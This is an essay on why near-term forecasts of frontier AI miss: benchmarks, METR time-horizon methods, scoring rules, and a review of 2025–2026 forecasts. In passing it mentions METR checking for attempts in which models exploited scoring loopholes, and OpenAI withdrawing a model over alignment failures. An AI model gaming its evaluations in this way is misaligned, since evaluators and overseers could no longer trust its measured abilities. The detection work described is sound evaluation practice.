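# Why near-term forecasts of frontier AI go wrong, and what coordinated efforts could add

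## What is being forecast, and why evaluators speak of driving in fog

A near-term forecast of frontier AI predicts what frontier models will be able to do, when and to whom their developers will release them, or what effects their use will have, and it comes true or fails within about eighteen months. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three internal models that were better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI).

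Near-term forecasters of AI find out whether they were right, often within months, and in the meantime companies, lawmakers and investors act on their predictions. An older debate, about when machines will match humans at most kinds of work, covers years and decades, and its participants seldom find out soon whether they were right.

### Capabilities, releases and effects

A capability forecast predicts how well AI models will do on a test by a given date. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) revisited a possibility he had earlier taken seriously, that the best models would by then complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The tasks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, reached about three hours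 on the same measure, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump.

A release forecast has to name the model, the date and the people who will get access. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of alignment failures, meaning that it did not reliably behave as its developers intended. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #188*, the company instead offered GPT-6.1 Sol at a much lower price than Astra's. A forecast that named Astra was therefore wrong, even though a forecast of "a GPT-6.1 model" by the end of October was right. In the same week Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi could not yet use, so a forecast of its "launch" would have been right only if an announcement counts as a launch.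 Thezvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had moved on to Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November.

The effects of AI that people forecast include use, revenue, jobs and incidents. In September 2026, a forecaster might have tried to predict how much the median OpenAI researcher would use AI agents a month later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts that use at $2,400 a day in October, at the list prices outside customers pay, up 62% from September. Use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day, more than double the September figure. These amounts depend on budgets and working habits as well as the quality of the models, so a forecaster could not have worked them out from test scores alone.

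Skill at forecasting one kind of target does not automatically carry over to another. The AI Digest ran a survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, in which participants forecast both test results and social effects for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, rose faster than the combined forecast, while AI's prominence among the public's concerns rose more slowly, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, suggests that skill doesn't carry over because people who predicted capabilities well did so largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, and there is seldom such a line to extend in politics or culture. Nardo adds that these less predictable domains increasingly determine how AI will go.

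### Benchmarks, time horizons and the ECI

Most capability forecasts refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. An early example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, where guessing earns 25%. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Such scores rank models that took the same test, but it is not obvious how to convert them into scores on a harder test. This is a particular problem for forecasters. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out in 2025 that nobody could predict how the models of 2027 would score on suitably difficult tests, because nobody had written those tests yet.

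For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on software and research tasks that took from seconds to hours. It then ran AI models on the same tasks and calculated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025, and Lee gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as 12 hours. These figures refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus stresses that the tasks are all software tasks and that success half the time is a low bar. METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which are much shorter.

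The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI, a research institute, computes from many benchmarks. Models that took different tests can share one scale because enough models took several of the tests to show which are harder. Unlike an hour of work, a point on this scale has no everyday meaning, but the index covers a broader range of skills than METR's tasks. The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. In May 2026, Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, scored near the top of what METR's tasks could measure, but Marcus noted that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* used the index as one of four measures and found a clear acceleration that seemed to begin with the "reasoning" models of 2024. It warned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same speed-up.

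### What makes a forecast usable

Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), collected several alarming predictions from November 2026. In one of them, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. He gave no numerical probability, so if the six months pass without such a disaster, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong, or by how much.

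A usable forecast needs a probability, a date and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. A forecast of a quantity needs a distribution instead of a single probability, such as "about twenty hours, with a 10% chance of more than sixty".

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and models of AI progress, and they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without its automated ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Because the milestone is defined, others can disagree with them precisely. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance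 of the same event in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. However, outsiders cannot observe what a company would rather do, so two honest judges could differ by months over when the milestone was reached.

Even a question about a published number needs careful wording. For the question "Will any model have a time horizon above 24 hours by December 31?", the question writer must specify the success rate, the version of the task suite (METR has used two), and whether METR's central estimate is enough or the lower end of its uncertainty range must also exceed 24 hours. The question also needs a rule for missing data, because METR cautions on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may take some time to measure a new model or may not measure it at all. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, prediction platforms' resolution criteria regularly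 surprise forecasters.

Once questions resolve, two ideas help to judge the forecaster. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a price on each answer:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

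| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen therefore receives a penalty of 0.81, more than twice the 0.36 for a forecast of 60%. Squaring the error also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected penalty for answering p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the event's uncertainty, and no answer can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for the honest answer and 0.33 for an exaggerated 90%.

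Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. Someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but their answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. AI forecasters are also hard to judge because many of a year's questions depend on the general pace of progress, so one lucky guess about that pace can produce many good scores.

### Who forecasts, and which decisions depend on it

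People have been trying to forecast AI in this disciplined way for several years. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, already listed a tournament on the prediction platform Metaculus, another by the Forecasting Research Institute, the work of the forecasting group Samotsvety, and questions on the platform INFER. Such institutes and platforms draw on subject experts, volunteers, and superforecasters, who are people selected for their accuracy in past tournaments. A commissioned team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten, and specialised AI systems now equal or beat top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found such systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which take the form "if this happens,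 how likely is that?". The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is conditional in this way because it includes a proviso about a slowdown.

Evaluators such as METR also make forecasts, because judging whether a model is safe to develop further partly means judging the models that will come next. AI companies forecast too, and they know their own plans but also have products to sell. Even so, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over eighteen months in which most other groups underestimated progress.

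Some safeguards depend directly on the answers. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November METR put the pace of progress there at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls well inside that range, and whether Anthropic has reached it also depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

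Staffing has the same timing problem. At OpenAI, the documented weeks that researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and the growth sped up significantly after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A good forecast of such incidents would have given OpenAI a reason to hire sooner.

Lawmakers work more slowly still. Mother Jones describes how requirements for independent audits of AI companies are taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and debate in Congress. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Such rules have to be written for models that do not exist yet. The International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence for governments, first appeared in January 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report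 can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that the report's leaders published an early update that October because they had decided a yearly edition could not keep up. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study METR's time-horizon chart for hints of a boom or a slowdown, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the trend continues.

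### A short view at rising speed

A driver in fog sees only the next stretch of road, and the faster the car goes, the less time there is to brake. People who forecast frontier AI are in a similar position, and evaluators have documented both how little forecasters can see ahead and how fast AI is advancing.

When the specialist evaluator METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model of late 2025, it judged the risks from further development over only the next six months, and on the assumption that the trend would not break. Developers' arguments that their systems are safe often need a longer view. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments commonly assume that evaluators will observe precursors of a dangerous capability before it arrives. To do so, evaluators need tests that are still hard enough to show what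 a model cannot do, and a METR researcher has written in *We're actually running out of benchmarks* that few such tests remain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, describe both parts of the problem in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

If AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, a six-month forecast has to cover as much progress as a one-year forecast used to, and a company or ministry that once had a year to prepare for a given advance has only six months.

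Forecasters cannot measure exactly how fast AI is improving either. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee could not say in April 2026 whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. By November, METR had seen far more evidence from inside Anthropic and was more willing to call the acceleration real. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

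Thezvi does not accept poor visibility as an excuse for the forecasters who changed their minds after METR's assessment. In thezvi's view, they were mostly correcting an earlier failure, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace in public for months. The criticism is persuasive about the general direction of progress but much less so about dates, as thezvi concedes, because on an exponential path small differences in acceleration become large differences in timing. The resulting advice is to distrust any plan that works only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2027, or only if it doesn't.

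## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Thezvi's complaint that forecasters were slow to believe what the companies told them fits 2026 better than 2025. Several prominent forecasts overestimated progress in 2025, and some of the forecasters moved their predicted dates later only months before progress sped up. The errors also differed by subject. One group of forecasters came within a point of the year-end score on a mathematics test but predicted barely half of the AI companies' revenue.

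### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the design of the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people answered questions about the end of 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but few had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents already expected fast progress, so where their forecasts were too low, most other people's would probably have been even lower.

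| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in published software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
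| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that it said had scored 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was too low, and o3 had already passed it by New Year. The median from those who answered afterwards was too high. The overall median fell between the two and almost exactly matched the result.

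Part of the Cybench miss came from the survey itself. The organisers gave 35% as the record because they did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model, o1. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points. Added to 45%, that gain would have produced a forecast of 72%, which is ten points too low instead of twenty. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, the maintainers changed most of the tasks during the year, so its first and last scores are not fully comparable.

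The largest error was on revenue, which forecasters underestimated. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the $4.7 billion baseline used an old figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew almost fivefold. On public opinion, forecasters expected too much change, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than the median.

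The organisers also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise during 2025, 65% for the rating on models acting autonomously, and 30% for the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having risen. The three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues planned to declare the weapons question ambiguous. Without that question the average is 0.14, so whether the median forecaster did well or badly depends on one disputed resolution.

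More than a third of the respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions in the table, 77% of these ranges contained the outcome, though only 58% did for revenue. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored about the same, so a year of benchmark results did little to settle the disagreement about when such machines will arrive.

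### Ajeya Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra finished third in that survey. In January 2026, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue. She then forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

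She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised the figure to 24 hours because the doubling time seemed to have shortened recently.

She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, seven weeks after making it. By then METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that number literally, because METR has few long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. She gave more weight to the individual results. METR's collection contained 19 tasks with an estimated length above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She thought AI agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after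 ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the time horizon was more than 100 hours.

The old forecast implied a doubling about every five months, and the new one implies a doubling in just over three. This modest change in the assumed rate moved her central estimate far above a level she had given only a 20% chance of exceeding, so her original range was too narrow as well as too low. She has abandoned the old forecast, but nobody has scored it yet. The deadline is 31 December, and even then METR's tasks may be too short to settle the question.

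Her other January forecasts were also soon out of date. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December 2026. According to Todd, the first two had reached $100 billion by July. She also listed five things that AI probably could not do by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. In late November thezvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Alpoge's involvement makes it somewhat debatable whether this counts as "from scratch".

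### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast before the institute had published it.

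A reader objected under the post that this test had only 15 problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts had in effect forecast that two would be solved, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added just two to what AI could already solve. The small number of problems is a good reason not to read much into the size of the miss, but the forecast was still too low, especially compared with the even higher figure, 53%, that Todd gives for the end of 2025.

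Todd sat on the panel and has compared several of its other forecasts with events. He predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did, but the best models scored 94% by September. Most of the panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies already had more than that in July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Forecasts for the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared.

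This tally overrepresents forecasts that were too low, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proven too low as soon as progress passes it but can't be proven too high until the year ends. For example, Todd predicted $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies and suspects he was too optimistic, but his forecast can't be counted as a miss yet. The balance between low and high errors for 2026 will probably look somewhat less lopsided in January 2027.

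### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a fictional company whose AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, estimating for each numerical prediction how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, developments that fill twelve months of the scenario take about eighteen months in reality.

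The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about the pace of AI progress. That reason is sensible, but they chose the weights for a test of their own work. A plain average over all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 75%.

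The individual results were mixed. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score reaching 85% by the middle of 2025, but the real one was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, but its annualised revenue was around $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The revenue gap later widened. The scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Progress on time horizons can be graded as either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, because the project's original chart contained an error and did not match its model.

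Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, and were also attempting much larger training runs. Greenblatt thought that if both worked well, the 50% time horizon might jump to 8 hours by August 2025. Both expansions took place, but the horizon did not jump. It doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, and he noted that one unusually good model, o3, might account for all of the faster growth.

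He therefore expected steadier progress, with the horizon doubling about every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, it would have reached a little over six hours by February 2026 at that rate. METR's estimate for that month was twelve hours, although its uncertainty range started at about five. The horizon apparently reached eight hours about six months after the date he had considered for it, and by then he had already become more cautious.

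Anthropic made the boldest forecast of any company. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, can carry out tasks lasting weeks on their own, and can run in very large numbers at many times human speed. Anthropic gave no probability, and "we expect" could mean anything from just over 50% to near certainty.

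The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make this prediction testable. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets powerful AI as AI that can do practically all AI research without people, most other scientific research that can be done remotely, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI is obviously capable of none of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood Research put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%, mainly because existing trends pointed to a much later date.

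In late November 2026 the prediction is still open. The mathematical results meet much of the Nobel Prize part of the definition, at least in one field. However, AI has not taken over AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace, but people there still do much of the work. In July, Wiblin (2026) found in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the models were still poor at messy practical jobs such as running a shop. Early 2027 therefore looks too soon, but 6% may also have been too low, because the researchers who now expect automated AI research at some point in 2027 disagree with Anthropic only by months.

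Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and thought it might be writing essentially all code by about March 2026. When Redwood Research checked in the autumn of 2025, it judged that the 90% prediction had not come true, although the answer depends on what one counts. Wiblin gives Anthropic's own figure in mid-2026 as 80%, still short of the prediction most of a year after the deadline. The share of code AI writes is also a weak guide to how much it speeds up work. Anthropic staff estimated in 2025 that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, when it probably already wrote most of the code they kept.

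### Dates that moved later, then earlier

By the autumn of 2025, many forecasters had reacted to slower progress in AI that year than they had feared or hoped for. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029. In August he lowered it to about 15%. In 2026 he raised it to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering).

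The AI Futures Project's dates also moved later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value above all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Part of the change came from new measurements, which suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo had also decided, after seeing Opus 4.6, that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. This was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and later measurements cannot easily show whether it was right. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) and much earlier in November.

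Around the turn of the year, Wiblin was preparing a video on why experts' forecast dates were getting later. By the time he published it, programmers were already reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle substantial projects alone, and he now calls the video possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever put out. By July his own expected dates had moved about a year earlier. In the same review he noted that a boom in AI mathematics, which he had once thought might be close, had not come, "at least not yet". Two months later OpenAI announced what seems to be a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward.

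### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

The most careful comparison of experts with superforecasters found the two groups equally accurate overall. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from both groups for a tournament on threats to humanity, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result is only weak evidence about AI forecasts. On three AI benchmarks that the institute examined separately, both groups' forecasts were too low.

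Todd says superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress most, so his comparison favours the experts. When the two groups on the LEAP panel disagree, the experts usually predict more progress, which makes them more accurate in years when progress is fast. The same tendency would have counted against them if they had forecast an 8-hour horizon for August 2025. One year of fast progress cannot show whether the experts understood AI better or simply tend to predict higher numbers.

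The AI systems that now rival superforecasters are also hard to place in this ranking. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of them won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, but that contest covers all kinds of world events, not just AI.

Simple trend lines predicted time horizons well, provided the forecaster chose the right stretch of data. In late 2025 Redwood Research extended METR's long-run trend and got horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. A model passed the three-hour mark eight months early. The steeper trend among models since 2024 came much closer, and Wiblin said in July that horizons were still doubling every four months, as he had expected. Cotra chose a forecast between the two trends and soon judged it too low. Todd predicted an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of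 2026, when most of the panel expected three, and still seemed to be on track in October. Trend lines failed on revenue in 2025, however, and extrapolating earlier FrontierMath scores could not have predicted o3's result.

Whether these forecasts were too high or too low also depends on what they are compared with. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. He finds that both greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap between forecast and record at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Cotra's January forecast can therefore be far too low for METR's tasks, while the same number would be too high as a forecast for work inside a company.

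Each of these rankings rests on very few questions. The AI Digest survey had eleven, of which ten resolved. *AI 2027* had fifteen graded predictions, nearly half of them about computing power. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record, with 69 one-year predictions since 2018. Its makers count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But they graded their own predictions, and anyone can raise a hit rate by picking safer ones.

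The questions also overlap. SWE-bench Verified and revenue appear in both the survey and *AI 2027*, and the survey and the LEAP panel both used FrontierMath. Even where the questions differ, a single cause, such as a better training method, can push most of the answers the same way. Statisticians adjust for this by estimating how many independent questions a set is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between forecasters' errors on pairs of questions. Nobody has measured r for AI forecasts. If it were 0.5, the ten resolved questions in the AI Digest survey would provide about as much information on a forecaster's general tendency to guess high or low as two independent questions. Recruiting more than 421 people would not help, because they would all answer the same ten questions about the same year.

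## Why the tests stop measuring the newest models

It may never be clear whether Cotra's 24-hour forecast was right, because METR's estimates become unreliable once a model can do most of METR's long tasks. Other benchmarks have a similar problem as scores approach the maximum. In METR's case, the problem starts with the calculation that converts passes and failures into hours.

### From passes and failures to hours

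METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. If nobody has successfully completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

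In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a suite of 228 tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of work. Each model makes six to eight separate attempts at each task, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then uses staff review and software to look for attempts in which the model exploited a loophole in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

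P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h divided by 2^(1.39/β), so a flatter curve puts it further below the 50% horizon.

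For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures put the 80% horizon at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. Together they imply a β of about 0.41 and the following chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve is so flat that doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the model's success rate by only ten percentage points, so small errors in the measured success rate cause large errors in the estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its horizon would be nearly 24 hours, assuming a curve of the same steepness.

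METR has too few long tasks to tell those two rates apart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and with so few, luck alone can easily shift a success rate by ten points. Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, because a model tends to get the same result each time. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

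### Why the upper limit gives way

METR resamples its data to find out how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks. Its software draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times. The 95% confidence interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

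If a model fails most long tasks, nearly every random draw of tasks includes enough failures to pull the fitted curve below 50% within the suite's range of task lengths. But Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest tasks at least some of the time, so some draws contain hardly any long tasks that it regularly fails. In those draws, the curve is still above 50% at the longest task, and the horizon is wherever the curve crosses 50% beyond METR's data. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, although no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. The lower limit is firmer because METR has many more short tasks.

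On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus replied that this was true only at the 50% success level, and that the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure models at 80% or 95% success.

Marcus is right that models are far from reliable on these tasks, but the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In METR's published list of caveats, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper points out that two numbers describe the whole curve, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The same researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of them faulty. METR has 228 tasks in total.

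### How much depends on the analysis

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction changes a published horizon of 15 hours to 12 without anyone running the model again, so a forecasting question needs a rule about revisions.

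Later that month, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The results for Opus 4.6 were the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the limit of what the suite could measure.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
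| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on short tasks produce a lower 50% horizon, which seems paradoxical. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be flatter to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

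The adjustment for task lengths is much less certain. METR found that a fifth of its researchers' estimates were off by more than a factor of four. It has also probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, because an overestimate moves a task toward the top of the range. METR's best guess is that correcting this would reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but it could not rule out that the horizon would stay the same.

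All these figures fall in the lower part of the original interval. Cotra looked at the individual long tasks instead of the fitted curve and concluded that the 12-hour figure understated how good Opus 4.6 was. A question about the published number could easily have had a different answer from a question about what the model can do.

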